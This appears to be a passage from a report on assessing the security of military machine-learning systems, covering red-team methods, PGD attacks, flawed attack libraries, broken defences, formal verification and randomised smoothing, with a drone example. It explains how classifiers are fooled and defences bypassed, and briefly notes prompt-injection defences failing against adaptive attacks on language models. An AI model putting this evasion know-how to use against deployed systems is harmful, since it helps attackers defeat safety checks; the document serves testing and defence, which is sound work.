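Grosse and colleagues conclude that every attack they studied is possible in practice, but that researchers often assume too capable an attacker. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. In the survey, companies tended to draw either much more of their data from public sources or none at all. Most papers on black-box evasion assumed between 100 and 1,000 queries, or no limit, while only 4.8% of respondents allowed a number in that range and about 16% set no limit. Researchers may also have been too strict about the access an attacker needs, since almost half of the respondents build on third-party models, and an attacker who has poisoned one of those does not need access to the company's own data.

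Attempts to attack AI systems have been documented. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, often to claim unemployment benefits. Federal prosecutors say that a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Spammers sent Google millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI from the research organisation MITRE, describes how someone submitted slightly altered samples of a ransomware family to the VirusTotal service, which then misclassified it.

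Tay, the Gmail filter and VirusTotal all kept learning from new data after their release, which let outsiders influence their training. A drone with frozen weights doesn't have this weakness unless the army retrains it on pictures from the field. ATLAS also includes successful attacks on security products from Cylance and Proofpoint, but researchers carried those out as demonstrations, so they help estimate how likely an attack is to succeed but not how likely someone is to attempt one.

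These incidents show that people do attack machine learning. They also support Apruzzese and colleagues' argument, because the attackers used wigs, masks and bulk email.

Defenders of assessment can reply that civilian crime is a poor guide to war. A fraudster needs a cheap method that works often enough, whereas a state might spend millions and employ specialists to hide one missile launcher. Its soldiers may shoot down a drone and recover the model from its memory, which would give them white-box knowledge. A state also has a reason to keep a working attack secret until it is needed, in which case the attack would not appear in any database. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say that any attack will succeed given enough resources.

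But states also prefer cheap methods. Armies hid trucks under netting long before neural networks existed, and if a tarpaulin hides a truck from a drone, nobody will bother to design an adversarial pattern. A clean civilian record doesn't justify a low estimate of the risk to military systems, but that is no reason to settle on any particular high estimate. DARPA admits that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the question remains open.

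An assessment team that tests only tiny, carefully calculated changes to the input may approve a drone that fails against mud or a tarpaulin. Such simple attacks are the most likely, so they belong in the threat model even if they are of little research interest.

### Weighing model weaknesses against ordinary ones

An attacker looking for the easiest route may not attack the neural network. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describe a red-team method that takes this into account in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*. They assume that another team is carrying out a full cyber assessment of the system, and add to it what is specific to machine learning.

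The team begins by agreeing on the goal, the rules and the threat models. Its members should be independent of the developers, so that reporting problems doesn't put their careers at risk. They collect documents, interview the developers if possible, and scan the system for every point where someone could influence the model. They then look for weaknesses in the supporting infrastructure, in the model's ordinary performance and in its resistance to adversarial attacks. They exploit what they find and record the effects on the model and on everything downstream.

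Many of the attacks that security assessors look for require no knowledge of neural networks. An intruder could replace the trained model's file, alter data on its way to the model, or edit a settings file. Suppose a drone reports a truck when its network's score for "truck" is above 0.5. An intruder who raised that threshold to 0.99 could keep most trucks out of the drone's reports. A test of the model alone would not detect the change, because the weights would be the same.

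The team next estimates how much each weakness matters to the mission. A pattern that fools the network in nine pictures out of ten may do little harm if a person looks at every picture, or if radar is also used to check that the road is empty. The changed threshold may do more harm, because the person might see only the pictures the drone flags.

A buyer may be unable to supply everything the team needs. Smith and colleagues rate the training data, the evaluation data and the trained model as critical for the adversarial part, meaning the team cannot complete it satisfactorily without them. Buyers of a commercial model will often have no access to its training data. The final report should list what the team could not assess and the resulting risks.

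The paper presents the method as a starting point and reports no trial of it on a real system. The method includes a table for rating the risk from a model's ordinary performance as high, medium or low, but no procedure for estimating how likely an attack is. An example with invented numbers shows how that likelihood can change which weakness to fix first. Suppose the team finds that a printed pattern would work 60% of the time and an attempt to change the threshold 50% of the time, and that either would result in the loss of ten convoys. If there is a 10% chance that the enemy tries the pattern and a 30% chance that it tries to change the threshold, the expected losses are 0.6 and 1.5 convoys respectively. The settings file should then come first, especially since it is probably cheaper to protect. But if intelligence officers raise their estimate for the pattern to 50%, its expected loss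 rises to 3 convoys and the order reverses, even though the red team's measurements have not changed.

Protecting the settings file also wouldn't stop the pattern from working, because an enemy can cover a truck with it without entering the army's network. But the two kinds of weakness can make each other worse. An intruder who copies the model from a badly protected server can use it to design a better pattern, so ordinary security makes evasion harder but can't prevent it.

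## Testing a model by attacking it

Assessors usually get figures like the printed pattern's 60% success rate by attacking the model themselves. They fix a threat model, search for the worst input it allows and count how often the model fails. This is the most widely used form of security assessment, so premise 2, that assessment can find weaknesses or put a limit on them, depends heavily on how well it works. Successful attacks prove only a minimum level of weakness, because the search can miss other inputs that would make the model fail. A badly run attack therefore makes a weak model look secure.

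### From a threat model to a score

Suppose that testers of the drone's network assume the attacker wants it to label trucks as "empty ground" and has its weights, perhaps from a drone that crashed behind enemy lines. The testers also have to limit how much the attacker may change a picture, because every model fails if the attacker can change every pixel at will and cover the truck with a photograph of a field.

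Researchers measure the size of a change with formulas called norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A typical limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel by up to 8 shades out of 256. The $\ell_0$ norm is the number of changed pixels, however much each one changed. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. None of these describes a printed pattern on a truck very well, since the pattern changes one patch of the picture a lot and the rest not at all. For the drone, it would make more sense to limit the pattern to half a metre across and allow any colours that a printer can produce.

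Next comes the search. The standard method for a tester who has the weights is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one step many times:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the picture after $t$ steps and $y$ is the correct label. The loss $L$ grows as the model's scores move away from the correct label, and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then pulls back any pixel that has moved further than the limit $\varepsilon$.

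For example, a pixel might start at a brightness of 0.50, with a limit of 0.03 and a step of 0.01. If the gradient keeps pointing towards a brighter pixel, three steps take it to 0.53. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If changes to other pixels then reverse the sign of the gradient for this pixel, the next step darkens it to 0.52.

The gradient shows only the effect of small changes to a picture, so a search can get stuck where no small change helps the attacker, even though a much more damaging picture exists within the limit. Testers often repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. A popular variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts its step size during the search. Other attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error instead of searching within a fixed limit.

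The last step is to count the failures. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of attacks on image classifiers, define the attack success rate as the share of test pictures for which the attack finds a wrong answer within the limit:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i') \neq y_i \ \text{and}\ \lVert x_i' - x_i\rVert \le \varepsilon\big]$$

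$N$ is the number of pictures, $x_i$ is an original picture, $x_i'$ is the attacked version, and $f$ gives the model's label. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is $1 - \mathrm{ASR}$.

This definition includes pictures that the model gets wrong without any attack. Suppose the drone's network mislabels 50 of 1,000 pictures before the attack, and the attack causes another 250 errors. The attack success rate is then 30% and the measured robust accuracy is 70%. A tester who leaves out the 50 original errors will report a success rate of 250 out of 950, or about 26%, for the same model and attack. Anyone comparing two reports needs to know which count each one uses.

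### Why the score is only an upper bound

The 70% in that example is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy. If a stronger attack on the same pictures fools the model 550 times, the bound drops to 45%, even though the model hasn't changed. A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that picture, because anyone can feed the altered picture to the model and check. When an attack fails, the model may still be vulnerable, since a better search might have found an alteration that fools it.

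Different attacks also fool the model on different pictures. If the weaker attack succeeds on 40 pictures that survived the stronger one, there are 590 failures altogether and robust accuracy is at most 41%. Testers should therefore run several attacks and count a picture as lost if any of them succeeds:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any attack}} \;\le\; 1 - \max_a \mathrm{ASR}_a$$

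Averaging is a mistake here. The average of 30% and 55% is 42.5%, which would suggest a robust accuracy of 57.5%, but the stronger attack has already disproved that. (All these figures describe the 1,000 test pictures. An estimate for other pictures of the same kind carries a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.)

Testing on random inputs gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If a model fails on a share $p$ of all inputs of some kind, the chance that it passes 3,000 independent trials is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.001, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A reliability engineer would consider this an excellent result, and the test requires no knowledge of how the model works.

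The result of the 3,000 trials holds only for inputs drawn the same way, and an attacker draws them differently. The linear truck detector would pass 3,000 trials with slight random noise, yet someone who knew its weights could still hide a truck by changing each pixel by about one shade. Both results would be accurate, because the trials measure how often random noise causes a miss, while the attack tests whether any small change can cause one.

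Random trials give an upper bound on failures in ordinary use, while attacks give only a lower bound on failures against an adversary. Neither method gives an upper bound on the failures an adversary could cause, but for some models a mathematical proof can, within a stated limit.

### The tools used in defence

Few testers write their attacks from scratch. Many use the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library that IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page lists four threats the library covers: evasion, poisoning, model theft and attacks on the privacy of the training data.

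The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's reference page for evasion attacks, *art.attacks.evasion*, lists attacks on image classifiers, speech recognition and software that tracks objects in video. One attack needs only the model's final label, so a tester can use it to imitate an outsider who doesn't have the weights. Another designs patterns to be printed. During the design, it repeatedly places the pattern in pictures at different sizes and rotates it by up to 22.5 degrees, so that the finished pattern works in more than one position.

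That tool is close to what the drone's testers need, but they would have to check its settings. One version can also simulate changes in perspective, but this option is off by default. Because a drone sees trucks from many angles, a pattern designed without this option might fail in the field, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the network resists printed patterns.

Much of the defence work on such tools came out of GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a DARPA programme. When it announced GARD, DARPA (2019) complained that existing defences protected only against specific, predefined attacks. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, similarly complained that the tests often relied on simplistic measures that might have little to do with security. DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, describes a growing field of attacks that need less and less knowledge of the target.

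For testing, the GARD programme produced Armory, a virtual testbed in which researchers run a defence against known attacks in a realistic scenario, then change the scenario and run it again. Armory uses ART for the attacks. Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google built the testbed and its associated tools, which the programme released to the public. Testing in a scenario is better than reporting a score alone, because the tester has to specify what the system is for and what the attacker can reach. However, the results cover only the attacks that the testers chose to run.

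When DARPA (2021) announced the release, GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, said that trusting a system often comes down to knowing that it "has been tested by a skilled evaluator with the right tools and data". This is a sensible account of how an official who can't judge a model might come to trust it, but it leaves open whether the evaluator was skilled and the tools were right.

GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the JATIC (Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability) programme to supply software for testing military AI. IBM worked with JATIC to create HEART, the Hardened Extension of ART, according to the web page for a 2025 talk, *DATAWorks*. The page lists drones and surveillance among HEART's intended uses.

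HEART's introduction describes it as a curated subset of ART for engineers who test and evaluate models for the US Department of Defense. Its developers chose methods based on whether an attacker could carry out the attack physically, what kind of change the attack makes, and whether it requires knowledge of the model. HEART follows a common set of protocols, so engineers can combine it with other JATIC tools. It also records metadata about each assessment for quality assurance and has a graphical front end for people who write little code.

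The metadata may be the most useful addition, because a robust accuracy of 70% means little to a reader who doesn't know which attack produced it, with how many steps and within what limit. The front end also lets more people run tests, but these new users are the least likely to change a default setting that doesn't suit their model.

### When the same attack gives different results

AttackBench shows that default settings and small differences in code can have large effects. Cinà and colleagues compared 20 gradient-based attacks. Many had several versions across six public libraries and the inventors' own code, making 102 implementations in all. The targets were five networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and four trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries per picture. Calculating the scores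 counted as one query and calculating a gradient counted as another, so PGD could run for about 1,000 steps.

To rank the attacks, the researchers plotted robust accuracy against the size of the limit. The curve starts at the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures and falls as the limit grows, and a stronger attack brings it down sooner. They then constructed an ideal attack by taking, for each picture, the smallest successful change that any implementation had found. The optimality score measures how close a real attack comes to it:

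$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is the accuracy on unaltered pictures, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the limit at which the ideal attack fools the model on every picture. $A$ is the area under the real attack's curve up to that limit, and $A^{*}$ is the area under the ideal attack's curve. A score of 100% means the attack did as well as the ideal one, and 0% means it found no altered pictures within $\varepsilon_0$ that fooled the model. The final score is an average over the models.

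On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the total change to the picture (the $\ell_1$ norm), the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while ART's version scored 26%.

An invented example shows how an attack's optimality, which is not itself a robust accuracy, affects the robust accuracy a tester measures. Suppose a model labels 90% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the ideal attack reduces this to zero at a limit of 10. Averaged over all limits from 0 to 10, robust accuracy under the ideal attack is 30%. A tester using an attack with an optimality of 90.9% would measure about 35%, a small error. With an optimality of 26%, the tester would measure about 74% and might well approve the model.

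Cinà and colleagues trace most of the gap to the number of random starting points, which is five by default in ART's version and one in the original. Extra starts normally make an attack stronger, but this attack had to try a series of limits within 2,000 queries, and the extra starts used up the queries before it reached the smaller limits. ART's version calculated 354 gradients, compared with 755 for the original. A tester who runs ART's version at a single limit, with no cap on queries, might therefore get a good result. Part of the gap may also come from comparing two variants of the attack, because one results table labels the 90.9% entry as a form of APGD redesigned for $\ell_1$ limits.

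The gap is smaller for other kinds of limit, and ART isn't always the library that does worse:

| Pictures and limit | Better version of APGD | Worse version of APGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total change ($\ell_1$) | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 26% |
| CIFAR-10, largest change to a pixel ($\ell_\infty$) | Original code, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | AdvLib library, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
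| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | AdvLib library, 97% | Original code, 39.1% |

In the ImageNet cases, the inventors' own code performed poorly. Cinà and colleagues noticed that it used a different loss function from AdvLib's to guide the search. So a tester can't solve the problem by avoiding ART or by always using the original code.

The researchers also found programming errors, including one attack that crashes if a picture's label has a certain value. Letting an attack change a picture without limit exposes some faults of this kind, because the attack should then always succeed. If it doesn't, it is broken or misapplied. The Foolbox library's BB attack succeeded on only about 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 pictures in this test.

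None of the 102 implementations matched the ideal attack in every case, which is another reason to combine several. Cinà and colleagues warn on the project's website that incorrect evaluations may have inflated published results, and that the field may need to re-evaluate its best defences. This is reasonable speculation, since they compared attacks but didn't test each published claim. They also covered only image classifiers, so the size of these gaps for malware detectors or language models is unknown.

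The setting does not seem to have changed since. ART's documentation still listed five random starts as the default for APGD in June 2026. The notes for version 1.20.0, as copied in NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*, list no fixes and no changes to existing attacks except the removal of support for two older frameworks. One later version, 1.20.1, was the newest on Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page in June 2026. Other parts of the attack's code may have changed, so a tester today might not get the same 26%. ART's maintainers could reasonably defend the default, since it suits a tester with plenty of computing time.

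The same documentation also lists a default limit of 10 iterations per round for ART's version of a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner. Most implementations allow 10,000, according to Cinà and colleagues. ART's developers use a different search method that may need fewer iterations, but testers should verify this.

When a model passes a test that used a weak version of an attack, the failures the attack found are real, but the inputs it failed to break are in doubt, and the pass was based on those inputs. In the worst case, the attack is like a faulty tool that passes every model, and approval is almost no evidence that the model is good. The remedy is to run the test again with at least two implementations, raise the number of steps until the result stops changing, and include the settings in the report. *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, makes this easier by offering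 a package that runs attacks from several libraries, including ART, on the same model and compares the results.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that any certificate based on flawed attacks may be invalid. They say nobody should rely on off-the-shelf attacks without validating them, especially in safety-critical or regulatory work. They repeat the fall from 90.9% to 26% without mentioning that it applies to only one kind of limit, but their advice doesn't depend on that figure.

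### Defences that passed and then fell

Even a correctly implemented attack can fail if it doesn't suit the model. In many such cases, researchers published a defence against adversarial examples and reported that it had withstood strong attacks, but others then broke it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied largely on disrupting the gradients that the usual attacks need. The researchers designed new attacks that broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

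A spoiled gradient can mislead a tester. If the drone's developers add a step that rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before it reaches the network, a very slight change to a pixel usually makes no difference, because the rounded value stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to move in and stays where it started. The measured robust accuracy is then close to the model's ordinary accuracy.

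Rounding pixels to 16 levels doesn't remove the weakness, because the levels are about 0.067 apart and changing a pixel by 0.03 pushes it to the next level nearly half the time. An attacker can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, change the pixels accordingly, and check the result on the model with rounding in place. If a defence makes random changes to the picture instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

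Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is only hiding the gradient. Attacks without access to the weights may do better than attacks with it, a single large step may beat many small ones, or attacks may sometimes fail even with no limit on how much they can change the input. A tester should see the opposite in each case, and checking for these signs takes little effort.

An adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence works. After 2018, more researchers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing, but these tests could still miss weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry, 2020) reports successful attacks on all 13 defences it examined, which came from leading conferences. Researchers had attempted adaptive tests on most of them before publication. No single strategy would have been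 enough for all 13, and the paper concludes that testers cannot automate adaptive attacks and have to tune them by hand to each defence.

Automated platforms can go wrong even on simpler points. DEEPSEC, published in 2019, ran 16 attacks against 13 defended models. In a critique published the same year, Carlini objected that it used adversarial examples designed for undefended models, that errors made some of its attacks too weak, and that it averaged the results over attacks instead of taking the most effective attack on each defence. Averaging in this way turned 45% into 57.5% in the example with 1,000 pictures.

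In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported much the same pattern for language models, where most published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks failed once attackers adapted to them.

These cases count against a common way of testing, in which the people who built a defence run a fixed set of attacks and publish the score. They count less against testing itself, since testers found the weaknesses. The drone's supplier might run HEART's attacks on every new version of the network, which is cheap and will catch gross faults. Before anyone relies on the results, independent specialists should study the finished model with any defences in place and spend some weeks trying to get round them, although their time will cost far more than the software.

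### Why test if testing can't prove security?

Attacking a model in tests never shows that it is free of weaknesses. Even the best team may miss one, and a pass then gives false comfort. Vassilev and colleagues, in the NIST report, accept this limit but defend testing because it can make an attack require more resources than an attacker has.

Attacking a model before deployment shows its developers where it is vulnerable, but the model becomes harder to attack only when they fix what the testers found. The test also gives a rough idea of how much effort an attack takes. If three specialists with the model's weights and a month of computing time can't hide a truck from it with a half-metre pattern, then a militia with less skill and no weights probably can't either. The militia might get lucky, but a commander knows more about her risk than she did before the test.

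Suppose an outside attacker needs 1,000 queries to design a working pattern, and the system's owner allows 500 a day. The attack takes two days. If the developers retrain the network after a failed test and the number of queries needed rises to 100,000, the attack takes 200 days, which gives the owner a much better chance of noticing it and would lead most attackers to look for another way to attack the system.

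But the calculation depends on the threat model. An opponent who recovers the weights from a crashed drone can make as many queries as its computers allow, so the daily limit no longer helps. Testers should therefore measure how much effort an attack takes for someone who has the model, even if the owner thinks that situation is unlikely. The effort required can also fall sharply, because a team that spends months breaking a defence may publish code that could let the next attacker do it in an afternoon.

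How much risk an organisation should accept depends on the application, so Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend a level. An army that expects only smugglers to attack its drones can accept a model that would take a few weeks to fool. If it expects attacks from a state with captured hardware and a team of specialists, the same test result might be a reason to keep using the scout car instead of the drones.

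## Proving how a model behaves within limits

When an attack fails, the testers know only that their search found nothing. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. For the drone, the set might be all pictures that differ from one photograph of a truck by at most 8 shades in any pixel. If someone proves that the network labels all of them "truck", no attack within that limit can succeed on that photograph. Engineers call this formal verification and the programs that do it verifiers. For premise 2, verification can put an upper limit on a weakness, which attacks can't do.

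### A proof on a small network

Suppose a camera has only two pixels, with brightnesses $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both are 0.5 in the original picture, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1, so each lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network has two hidden neurons and adds up their outputs:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The function ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces any negative number with zero. Let $y$ be the score for "empty ground", and suppose the drone overlooks the truck if $y$ exceeds 0.3. The verifier has to prove that $y$ never exceeds 0.3.

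The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.2. The same bounds hold for $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and $h_2$. The output is therefore at most 0.4, which is too high to prove the limit of 0.3.

In fact $y$ can't reach 0.4. The first neuron gives 0.2 only if $x_2$ is 0.4, and the second gives 0.2 only if $x_2$ is 0.6. Interval bounds treat the neurons as independent, although both depend on the same pixels. A more careful verifier splits the problem according to whether each neuron is on (its sum is positive) or off. Within each case the network is linear, and ordinary algebra gives the maximum:

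| First neuron | Second neuron | Output $y$ | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | $2x_1 - 1$ | 0.2 |
| On | Off | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.2 |
| Off | On | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | 0.2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 0.2, so the limit of 0.3 holds. The verifier could also have proved this by splitting the range of $x_2$ at 0.5 and calculating interval bounds for each half. These bounds show that the output is at most 0.3 in both halves, which is just enough to prove the limit. Most leading tools combine splitting with quick bounds in this way, a strategy called branch and bound.

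If the limit were 0.15 instead, a single input such as $x_1 = 0.6$, $x_2 = 0.5$ would disprove it, and no verifier would be needed.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the usual definitions, by which a verifier is sound if everything it claims to have proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Interval bounds are sound because they never underestimate the maximum, but incomplete because they could not prove the limit of 0.3. Splitting every case is both sound and complete, given enough time. The paper points out that a search for adversarial examples is complete but unsound if it reports "safe" whenever it finds none. Soundness matters more to an official who has to approve a system, because an unsound verifier may lead her to approve a bad model, whereas an incomplete one may lead her to refuse a good one.

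Complete verification takes a lot of computation because $n$ neurons can produce $2^n$ cases. For 300 neurons that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far too many to check one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues, in the NIST report, see great potential in formal methods but list the computation they require, their poor scaling and the limited kinds of operation they support as the main drawbacks.

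### From Reluplex to the current tools

In practice, verifiers can rule out most cases without examining them, and Reluplex was the first to show this on networks designed for a serious practical use. Its test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. The developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

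Earlier developers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts infinitely many inputs between the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that 42 of the system's networks never output "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Their program often had to split only about 10% of the neurons into separate cases before the bounds determined the rest. Even so, one property took about four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and the program timed out on the other four.

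Some properties were false. In one case the verifier found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice when the other aircraft is far away and slower, failed for 35 networks. The developers decided this was acceptable because the networks favour repeating their previous advice. So when a verifier shows that a property fails, people still have to judge whether they chose the right property.

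Verifiers have become much faster since then. In the 2026 edition of an annual competition, three tools each solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, with a limit of about two minutes per task (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Solving a task means either proving the property or producing a valid counterexample. The competition has also grown, with 13 tools and 24 sets of tasks in the main track, compared with eight teams and 16 sets a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

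The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and disproved 1,182. Its results varied a lot between kinds of network:

| Network's job | Number of weights | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sorting sentences for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifying malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
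| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, using transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with mostly two-valued weights | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The sentence tasks make up almost a third of the total and use tiny networks, so the overall 94% is weak evidence of performance on harder cases. Size isn't the only thing that makes a network hard to verify. The winner had more trouble with the small-photograph transformers, which share their basic design with today's language models, than with networks 30 times as large, even though the transformers' developers had made them unusually shallow and narrow. VGGNet-16 has 138 million weights, but in some of its tasks the attacker can change only one pixel.

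The α,β-CROWN team proposed a set of 60 tasks that included hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches with PGD, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN produced 45 valid ones. On this set, a tester who relied on one standard attack would have called many vulnerable cases safe.

Verifiers are software and can have bugs. The organisers recorded at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. These totals don't separate false alarms from false proofs, which are the dangerous kind when deciding whether to approve a system.

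Some false proofs may also have gone unnoticed, because under the competition's rules a claimed proof stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, a tool that gave ten wrong answers on other tasks, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer tasks, while the next best tool proved 123. The task designers had removed most of the pictures for which they could find adversarial examples, so it is hard to tell whether ACT's additional claims are right.

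The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, though its makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. That record is encouraging, but a buyer would want a better reason to rely on the tool. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. A user would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the verifier.

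Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. The competition report includes networks that developers trained to be provable on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures. One of them, tested with a limit of 2/255 per pixel, labels 83.5% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% stay correct under any change within that limit. It ran out of time on another 6.6%. If its answers are right, robust accuracy on these pictures is between 66.0% and 72.6%. This range is much more informative than the upper bound from an attack. At a limit of 8/255, the proven share falls to 35.5%, and a network of the same design labels only 57.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, which is probably too few for a military drone.

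### Randomised smoothing

Another method, randomised smoothing, works for much larger models because it does not look inside the network. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common label. The guarantee applies to this combination of network and vote, called the smoothed classifier, rather than to the original network.

It works because a small change to the picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a clear majority can't disappear at once. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far the picture can move. If the network gives the winning label to noisy copies with a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is more than a half, no change smaller than

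$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote. $R$ is a distance in the $\ell_2$ norm, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.9, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

A change of 0.64 spread evenly over a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels would alter each pixel by 0.0064, or between one and two shades. A drone whose smoothed model has this radius would therefore withstand the change of one shade per pixel that hid a truck from the linear detector.

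The formula is exact, but a tester can only estimate $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical. If the network labels 925 of 1,000 noisy copies "truck", the tester can say with 99% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.9, and so that the radius is at least 0.64. The estimate has up to a 1% chance of being wrong, so if the tester certifies 10,000 pictures this way, up to 100 of the certificates could be wrong on average. A correct certificate covers every change within the radius, including the worst one, unlike a test that only counts the model's errors on random noise.

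More noise allows a larger radius, but it also makes the truck harder to recognize, which lowers $p$. With 1,000 copies and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, even a unanimous vote would certify a radius of only about 1.30 at the same confidence. The drone would have to run its network many times for each picture, which uses time and battery power.

Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes smaller than 0.5. The ordinary form of the method certifies only a ball around each picture. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers have since developed versions for other shapes, and also mentions a line of negative results.

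The same calculation can help an attacker. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses it to find altered pictures that a smoothed classifier will keep getting wrong, with high confidence, even after small further changes. An assessor might prefer such examples, since an attack is less likely to work through wind, dust and camera movement if a slight change can undo it.

### Estimating how many nearby inputs fail

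A third approach is to estimate how common failures are rather than try to rule out every one. A model is probabilistically robust on a picture if at most a small share of the possible changes within the limit, say one in 10,000, cause an error. Testers estimate this share by trying random changes, so the method needs little computation and works on large models.

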